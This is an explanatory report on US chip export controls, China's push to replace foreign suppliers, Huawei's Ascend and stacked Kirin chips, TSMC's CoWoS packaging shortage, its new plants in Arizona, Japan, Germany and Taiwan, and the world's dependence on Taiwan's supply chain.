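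SJ Semiconductor mattered most for AI chips. Huawei's chip design unit, HiSilicon, had sent what one executive called an "elite task force" there two years earlier to improve packaging for its AI processors. A second executive said packaging was easier to master than advanced chipmaking. SiEn was much further behind. TSMC was making 3 nm chips, and a test line mainly shows that a process can work, not how many good chips it will yield. None of the three companies answered Nikkei Asia's questions, so these assessments rest on unnamed industry sources. Washington put SiEn and SwaySure on the Entity List that same month, which suggests it took both seriously.

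Nikkei Asia concluded from these cases and a wider review of Chinese suppliers that US controls had kept China from producing the most advanced chips but had sped up the replacement of foreign technology almost everywhere else. It said China now had competitive suppliers of circuit boards, chip substrates, displays, batteries, camera lenses and several kinds of ordinary chip. Competition had also become fierce, and the price of a vapour chamber, which cools premium phones, fell from $12 to $2 in a year.

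The evidence for the second half of that conclusion is uneven. Chinese display and battery companies, with heavy state support, were already growing strongly before Huawei was blacklisted and would probably have kept growing without the blacklisting. The evidence is stronger for chipmaking equipment, where the sources describe customers who changed suppliers because they feared losing access. New US export rules caused alarm in 2022, as American engineers suddenly stopped supporting Chinese customers. When Washington tightened its rules again on 2 December 2024, some Chinese toolmakers announced that they had already replaced the American components in their systems.

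### Do the controls speed up self-sufficiency?

On the SOPA panel, a month before the broad restrictions of October 2022, Cheng said the American measures would "definitely slow down" China's technological progress, but she was not sure they were a good strategy in the long term. She said a country that shuts its competitors out may lose sight of what they are doing.

Asked whether the policy could backfire, Cheng compared China to a country that has always bought its milk at the supermarket and suddenly can't. It has to breed cows, find out what grass they eat, build the processing machines and organise the transport. An unnamed chip executive had used almost the same comparison in her May 2021 article with Li. In her view, the crackdown was helping China find its weak points, but fixing them would take a very long time.

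"Export controls are quite effective," Martijn Rasser, then a managing director at the research company Datenna, told Nikkei Asia in the December 2024 article. He said Huawei could get small quantities of chips with the performance it wanted, but low yields made them uneconomic, and he did not think the approach was sustainable. He also argued for acting early, because American leverage shrinks with time. In 2021 he had said that total Chinese self-sufficiency was unrealistic, but that China could build an industry that competed globally.

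Antonia Hmaidi of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a think tank in Berlin, gave a partial answer to Rasser in the same article. She said Chinese chip companies don't have to be profitable and China has plenty of electricity, so for many purposes it can use larger and less advanced chips. A high price may therefore not be an obstacle if the state is willing to pay it. But low yields also reduce output. If a foundry can't buy more machines, halving the yield halves the number of working processors, and subsidies can't fully make up for that.

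Much of the disagreement is about what would have happened without the controls. American officials argued that Beijing wanted self-sufficiency anyway, since the government had set a target of 70 percent for chips in 2015. If China would have replaced foreign suppliers regardless, the controls did Washington little harm and gave it more time. Yet the target alone had not persuaded Chinese factories to buy Chinese tools, and by 2020 production in China still met only 15.9 percent of the country's demand for chips. On that evidence, the controls did speed up substitution by giving local suppliers customers. Those suppliers still had not caught up in the technology that matters most for AI. GBH's *In the shadow of U.S. export controls* reported in December 2025 that China could design and prototype fairly advanced chips but had not mastered mass production.

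By the end of 2024 Washington was openly trying to slow the replacements as well. Rhodium Group's *Slaying Self-Reliance* calls the December 2024 rules "remarkably candid" about aiming to impair China's chip production. *Huawei's 'Spare Tyre 2.0' and the Limits of US Sanctions*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, recommends that the main supplier countries coordinate their controls, which would make it harder to replace an American part with a Japanese or European one. It acknowledges that stopping China's strategy altogether may be unrealistic.

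### China's AI chips in 2026

Chinese AI chipmakers no longer struggle to find buyers. Bernstein Research put Huawei's share of China's AI chip market at 23 percent in 2024, far behind Nvidia's 66 percent. By May 2026, Nvidia's Jensen Huang was saying that his company had largely conceded the market to Huawei. In June, a procurement executive told the Financial Times that almost every Chinese AI chipmaker had sold out (*Huawei's big comeback tests limits of US chip controls*).

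The shortage is in manufacturing. In February Nikkei Asia reported that China wanted to raise its output of relatively advanced chips from under 20,000 wafers to 100,000 within one or two years (the industry usually counts wafers per month). One source mentioned a further 500,000 by 2030. SMIC, Hua Hong (the country's second-largest foundry) and several Huawei-linked companies were expanding or preparing to start advanced production. Huawei's latest Ascend chips used an improved version of SMIC's 7 nm process that is meant to perform like 5 nm. According to KrASIA's republished text, central and local governments helped decide how much capacity each chip designer got, and Huawei had priority. An executive at a foreign toolmaker that supplies SMIC doubted output could grow so quickly under the equipment restrictions, and sources said even a drastic increase would probably not meet Chinese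 demand.

In May He Tingbo, who runs Huawei's chip business, presented a way around Huawei's lack of EUV machines. Her method, called LogicFolding, stacks a chip's logic circuits in layers instead of shrinking them, so more transistors fit in the same area and signals travel shorter distances. She said a phone processor built this way has 55 percent more transistors in the same area and 41 percent better power efficiency than a conventional design, according to KrASIA's *Huawei says new Kirin chip for phones overcomes US clampdown*. Huawei said the approach could match 1.4 nm chips by 2031. Nikkei Asia's profile of her, *Inside Huawei's chip comeback*, reported her view that the method would make EUV tools unnecessary.

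TSMC and Intel plan to start making 1.4 nm chips around 2028 and 2029, so Huawei was promising to be two or three years behind. Fortune's *Huawei touts chip breakthrough to shorten gap with TSMC* (2026) put the current gap between TSMC and Huawei with SMIC at about five years. Huawei kept the first part of its promise on 7 September, when it launched a folding phone with a stacked processor, according to People's Daily Online's *Huawei unveils high-performance Kirin 9050 Pro chip* (2026). The launch does not show how many of these chips SMIC can make or at what yield. For AI processors, which need more layers of denser logic and memory, He herself said the method would not be ready until 2030. Critics pointed out to the Financial Times that foreign chipmakers could also stack their own, more advanced circuits.

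Until then Huawei makes up for weaker chips by using more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 system links 384 Ascend processors, and Huawei says it has more total computing power and memory than Nvidia's NVL72, which links 72. Hmaidi described this trade-off in 2024, but it uses more chips as well as more electricity, and Huawei is short of chips. In August the Ascend 910C was sold out in China, and DIGITIMES (2026) reported that domestic chips still could not fully replace Nvidia's H200. Peddie (2026) reported in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* that at its annual conference in September, Huawei brought forward the training version of its next chip, the Ascend 960, by nine months and admitted that supply could not keep up with demand.

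The procurement executive who told the Financial Times about the sold-out chipmakers attributed the rush to surging demand for inference. In the Middle East and Central Asia, Huawei had also begun to market systems that run a model from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek on its 950DT chips, but its ambitions abroad remained limited, partly because of the shortage. Training a leading model is harder than inference because thousands of chips have to work together for weeks. People familiar with Huawei's plans told the newspaper that the company still only hoped its next, larger clusters would be able to do it.

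## Where AI chip production is scarce and why it is hard to move

Even companies that Washington allows to buy from TSMC and Nvidia have to wait for AI chips. The delay often comes in packaging, after the wafer is finished. In July 2026 C.C. Wei, TSMC's chairman and chief executive, said packaging capacity was so tight that it was limiting his customers' growth, according to the transcript of the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026).

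### How packaging became the limit

An AI processor works through data faster than ordinary memory can deliver it, so CoWoS puts the memory next to the processor. Asia Business Daily's *TSMC Expands Advanced Packaging Outsourcing, Boosting Orders for Korean Post-Processing Equipment Makers* describes two stages. In the first, called "chip on wafer", TSMC mounts the processors and stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) side by side on an interposer, a layer with very fine wiring that carries data between them. In the second, the assembled unit goes onto a substrate, a small board that connects it to the rest of the server.

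A processor cannot be used as an AI chip until it has been through both stages. The scarcest of processors, HBM and packaging capacity therefore limits output. If TSMC could make processors for 100,000 units a month but package only 60,000, the other 40,000 would sit in storage, or customers would order fewer wafers.

Wei's response to a rival packaging method from Intel suggests that a shortage of packaging was limiting TSMC's wafer sales. When analysts asked him in July about the method, EMIB-T, he said he welcomed it because customers who found packaging elsewhere could buy more wafers from TSMC, and wafers are most of its business.

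TSMC has struggled to expand its packaging capacity fast enough. Analysts at Shinhan Investment told Asia Business Daily that TSMC has a virtual monopoly on CoWoS, that packaging machines take a long time to arrive, and that Nvidia reserved capacity early. The newspaper put TSMC's CoWoS capacity at 90,000 to 120,000 wafers a month, with more than half going to Nvidia. TSMC used to outsource only the second stage, but in August 2026 it began outsourcing chip-on-wafer work as well. ASE, the world's largest packaging company, nearly doubled its investment for the year to $10.5 billion. The shortage also helps explain why Huawei put engineers into SJ Semiconductor, its packaging partner in China.

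By late 2026, wafer capacity had become a limit on AI chip production alongside packaging. Chen (2026) reported in September, in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*, that TSMC was short of capacity for 3 nm and 2 nm wafers, most of which went to Nvidia and Apple. In October, Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* relayed a report, unconfirmed by TSMC, that CoWoS prices might rise by up to 20%. It put the wait for equipment at eight months.

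AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026) forecasts that CoWoS capacity will double from 130,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 260,000 by 2028. *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026) cites market talk of at least 200,000 in 2027. TSMC has not published such figures.

Some of the demand may be inflated, as it was when customers double-booked in 2021. Wei said he believed what each customer told him about its needs, but that "all the truth together is not a truth". TSMC now checks the progress of its customers' data centres to make sure its chips don't end up in storage. That makes a repeat of 2022 less likely, though customers building data centres may still not earn enough to keep buying chips.

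### Panels and glass cloth

Nikkei Asia (2024) reported in June that TSMC was exploring a "radical new" way to package chips, on rectangular substrates instead of round wafers. Intel and Samsung were testing the idea too.

The advantage comes mostly from the panel's shape. TSMC cuts rectangular units from round packaging wafers, so the curved edge leaves gaps too small for a unit. A standard wafer is 300 millimetres across, and a square panel 300 millimetres on a side has 27 percent more surface. If the units are 50 millimetre squares and the cuts between them take no space, the wafer holds 21 in straight rows and the panel holds 36. With 100 millimetre squares, the wafer holds four and leaves 43 percent of its surface unused, while the panel holds nine.

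AI chips are moving towards those larger sizes. Engineers measure packages in reticles. One reticle is the largest area a lithography machine can print at once, about 858 square millimetres. 张 (2026), in *台积电法说会*, an account of TSMC's October 2026 earnings call, says the company is mass-producing five-reticle packages and developing versions of nine and 14. Fourteen reticles come to about 12,000 square millimetres, more than the larger square in the example. Forecasts of CoWoS capacity therefore overstate the growth in finished AI chips, because they are measured in wafers and each wafer will hold fewer packages. Each package will contain more computing power, which partly offsets this.

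TSMC calls its panel method CoPoS (chip on panel on substrate). In June 2026, two years after the Nikkei Asia story, Chen (2026) reported Wei's estimate in *TSMC chair says CoPoS could scale within years*. In July Wei said that a line for a cheaper alternative to CoWoS, presumably CoPoS, needed about another year before customers could use it. Nikkei Asia was right that TSMC was moving toward panels, but panels have not eased the shortage so far.

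The substrate under the package depends on another scarce material, glass cloth, which is woven from very fine glass fibre and keeps substrates and circuit boards flat when they heat up. In January 2026 Nikkei Asia reported that Apple and Qualcomm were competing with buyers of AI chips for it. Phone processors don't need CoWoS, but they do sit on substrates, so AI demand for glass cloth can delay phone production. Apple had to compete for the cloth even though it is one of TSMC's two dominant customers for advanced chips.

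Wei described the same spillover at TSMC's shareholder meeting in June, saying that supply restrictions were "everywhere". He expected PC makers to respond to the memory shortage by putting less memory in their machines (Wang 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*). Chipmaking equipment was also scarce, and its makers blamed missing components, as they had in 2022. A month after the meeting, TSMC's finance chief told investors that he saw no bottleneck to the company's expansion because it orders its tools well in advance. Both accounts can be true if TSMC gets its tools first, in which case smaller chipmakers probably wait longer.

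### The "resilience myth"

When Cheng and Li published their "resilience myth" investigation in July 2022, the US Senate had just approved the $52 billion CHIPS Act, and governments worldwide had promised more than $100 billion in subsidies to bring chip factories home. Cheng and Li argued that this money pays for the factories, which are the visible end of the supply chain. A new factory still needs hundreds of chemicals, gases and parts, many of which come from a handful of suppliers in other countries.

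Rotarex of Luxembourg had almost 80 percent of the market for the ultra-pure gas cylinder valves that chipmakers use, and made them only in Luxembourg. Executives told Nikkei Asia that a newcomer would need 10 to 20 years to get through the tests and government certification. Developing the mirrors for ASML's machines with another maker would take at least five to ten years to produce the first results. An executive at the Japanese chemicals company Daikin said a chemical plant takes longer to build than a chip factory because of the environmental assessments.

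China had already tried to solve these problems with money. A state fund raised 138.7 billion yuan in 2014 and another 204 billion in 2019, and private and local investors added much more. Yet chips made in China met only 16.7 percent of the country's demand in 2021, up from 12.7 percent a decade earlier. Morris Chang, TSMC's founder, warned Americans that they could spend several hundred billion dollars and still have an incomplete supply chain that would cost far more to run than the existing one.

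But few politicians had promised a complete supply chain. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, had said that no country or continent could be entirely self-sufficient, and the US Treasury secretary, Janet Yellen, wanted to rely on friendly countries. The article countered that friendly countries also have disputes. In 2019 Japan restricted exports of photoresists, light-sensitive chemicals whose supply its companies dominate, during a trade dispute with South Korea.

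Some of the executives Nikkei Asia interviewed favoured moving part of the chain. JT Hsu of Boston Consulting Group thought complete self-reliance was close to impossible, but said the shortage had shown that the industry needed some spare capacity. Bertrand Loy, who ran the American materials company Entegris, was investing in only certain countries and products because he couldn't afford to build everything everywhere.

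The article also warned that if every region built its own factories, the world would have too much capacity and some plants might stand idle. Instead, AI has made advanced chips scarce. The warning has been more accurate for older process nodes. TSMC said in July 2026 that demand there was weak outside a few areas such as power-management chips, which AI data centres need in large numbers, and image sensors.

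### TSMC's new plants

TSMC's expansion is the best test of the argument, because the company had generous support and customers who wanted the chips. The table compares its main projects abroad with two new plants in Tainan, in southern Taiwan.

| Plant | What it makes or will make | Start of production |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona, first | Advanced chips | Fourth quarter of 2024 |
| Arizona, second | 3 nm chips | Planned for the third quarter of 2027 |
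| Kumamoto, first | Image sensors and other chips on older nodes | Late 2024 |
| Kumamoto, second | 3 nm chips, including AI chips | Planned for 2028 |
| Dresden | Car and industrial chips on older nodes | Under construction |
| Tainan, two new plants | 3 nm chips | Planned for the first half of 2027 and the first half of 2028 |

In July 2023 TSMC delayed production at its first Arizona plant from 2024 to 2025, saying it could not find enough skilled workers to install the machines. The following January Nikkei Asia (2024) reported that the second plant might also be delayed, to 2027 or 2028. The first plant then started production a few weeks or months before its revised date. In January 2026 TSMC moved the second plant's start from 2028 to the second half of 2027 because American customers wanted chips sooner, according to Focus Taiwan. The new date is still within the range Nikkei Asia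 gave.

High costs have been harder to get rid of. Quarterly profit at TSMC's American subsidiary fell from NT$4.2 billion to NT$41 million in the third quarter of 2025, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Arizona Hit by Q3 Profit Drop* (2025). 张 writes that TSMC expects its foreign plants to take almost two percentage points off its gross margin in 2026 and three to four points in the next few years. TSMC can afford that with a gross margin of 66 percent, but a chipmaker with ordinary margins would find it much harder.

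Taiwanese suppliers have followed TSMC to Arizona. Chen (2026), in *Weekly news roundup*, reports that they were hiring locally, applying for visas and hoping to recreate the Hsinchu Science Park, the centre of Taiwan's chip industry, there within a decade. They faced costs two to three times higher than at home and expected little profit in the near term. This supports Cheng and Li's argument about the supply chain, but also shows that suppliers will move if the customer is important enough.

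In July 2026 TSMC raised its commitment again, adding $100 billion for at least four more plants and bringing the total to $265 billion. Wei would not give a timetable and said it depended on the market. By October TSMC had also sent a team to look at sites in Texas.

Japan's government agreed to pay up to 476 billion yen ($3.5 billion) towards TSMC's first plant in Kumamoto, which began volume production at the end of 2024, according to the transcript summary from Futu (2025). TSMC was still adding capacity for image sensors there in 2026. Construction of the second plant had begun by October 2025, but TSMC had not yet set a date for production (TrendForce, 2025). The second plant was meant for less powerful chips, but in February 2026 TSMC switched it to 3 nm so that it could make AI chips. Caixin Global's *TSMC to Make Advanced AI Chips at New Japanese Plant* (2026), which carries Nikkei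 Asia's report, says the change would help Japan secure a domestic supply. Production should begin in 2028, according to Focus Taiwan.

TSMC's talks with suppliers about a plant in Dresden, Germany, were first reported in December 2022. TSMC had started building the plant by October 2025, according to Webull's *TSMC (TSM) Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025). It will serve carmakers and industrial companies, which suffered most in the chip shortage of 2020 to 2022. It won't make AI chips, so it won't reduce Europe's dependence on Taiwan for them.

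TSMC still builds plants much faster in Taiwan than in Arizona. It announced the second of the Tainan plants in October 2026 and expects it to be in production by the middle of 2028, at most 20 months later. In Arizona, the second plant's building was complete by April 2026, but TSMC needs until the third quarter of 2027 to install the machines and start production, so that stage alone takes at least 14 months. TSMC may have prepared the Tainan site before it announced the plant, so the difference in speed could be smaller.

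The United States is also behind in packaging. In January 2026 TSMC was still applying for a permit to build its own advanced packaging plant in Arizona. Amkor, an American packaging company, plans a $7 billion plant there that would work with TSMC's. Until such plants open, wafers made in Arizona may have to cross the Pacific to become AI chips, and AsiaAI.FYI expects this to continue for at least some of the output. AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), so an American wafer plant cannot produce them on its own.

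### Suppliers that leave China

Other companies are moving out of China. Cheng and Li have reported on electronics and server suppliers that shifted production to Southeast Asia, often at the request of customers worried about US-China tension. Chinese rivals followed them there. A Taiwanese or Japanese supplier that moved to escape the conflict could face higher costs and the same competitors.

Production of chip substrates, which every advanced chip needs, is part of this movement. In January 2024 Nikkei Asia reported that the Austrian company AT&S, which supplies AMD, would begin production in Malaysia late that year, ahead of its competitors. Kinsus, a Taiwanese supplier to Nvidia, had rented a plant there. But Malaysia's new factories still depend on imported materials such as glass cloth.

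The Taiwanese packaging company Powertech was scaling back in China and considering Japan instead. Its chairman, D.K. Tsai, said running a packaging plant in Japan cost roughly twice as much as in Taiwan. ASE was also considering Japan, if it could find land, and planned more factories in the United States and Mexico. None of these companies had a cheaper alternative to the location it was leaving, and most were adding sites as a hedge. Spreading the supply chain over more countries makes it less exposed to any one government, but it also adds borders where shipments can be held up.

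### Taiwan's exposure

In August 2022 Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taipei, and Beijing responded with military exercises. Nikkei Asia also reported stricter Chinese customs checks on goods from Taiwan. Electronics makers assemble many products in China from Taiwanese parts, so a few days' delay at a port can stop an assembly line. China can therefore cause disruption without a blockade, and it can easily tighten or relax the checks. But they also hurt factories in China, which limits how far Beijing would want to take them.

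A year later Nikkei Asia and the Financial Times published a joint project on the world's dependence on Taiwan. That dependence has not fallen much since. TSMC plans 13 advanced chip and packaging plants in Taiwan over the next few years and five or six abroad, so about 70 percent of its new plants will be on the island. Production elsewhere is growing, but from a very small base, and Taiwan's production is growing too.

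Wei thinks Taiwan is the best place to do this work. *TSMC chairman dismisses rival cluster pushes, says Taiwan's supply chain remains unmatched* (Chen, 2026) covers his remarks to reporters in June 2026. Taiwan has dozens of companies close together that make parts of the same AI systems, and Wei named Hon Hai (Foxconn), Asustek and Wistron. When a tool breaks or a design changes, the supplier can be at the factory the same day. Wei pointed out that a South Korean competitor now promises to catch up with TSMC within ten years, but set the same goal 20 years ago. He has an obvious interest in favoring Taiwan, but the high costs in Arizona and the faster schedule in Tainan support his view.

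Washington's argument starts with the harm the US would suffer if Taiwan stopped shipping chips. The Commerce Department estimated that the chip shortage cost the American economy $240 billion in 2021, when the factories were still running. It also noted that the Javelin missiles the US was sending to Ukraine contain advanced chips. Yellen argued in April 2022 that no country should be able to use its control of key materials or technologies to disrupt the American economy. She was thinking more of China and Russia than of Taiwan, but a blockade of Taiwan would give Beijing that kind of power over chips China does not make.

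The two sides mostly agree on the facts. A plant in Arizona costs more than one in Taiwan, and Washington accepts the extra cost as insurance. How much protection the plant provides depends on the rest of the supply chain. Washington's 2021 supply chain review listed fluorspar, the mineral used to make the plastics in chipmaking valves, as a critical material in short supply, but did not mention that chipmakers depend on it. If a crisis closed Taiwan's ports, an Arizona factory could keep making wafers until its chemicals or spare parts ran out. Those wafers could become AI chips only if someone outside Taiwan could package them, so in such a crisis the packaging plants planned in Arizona would be more useful than another wafer plant.
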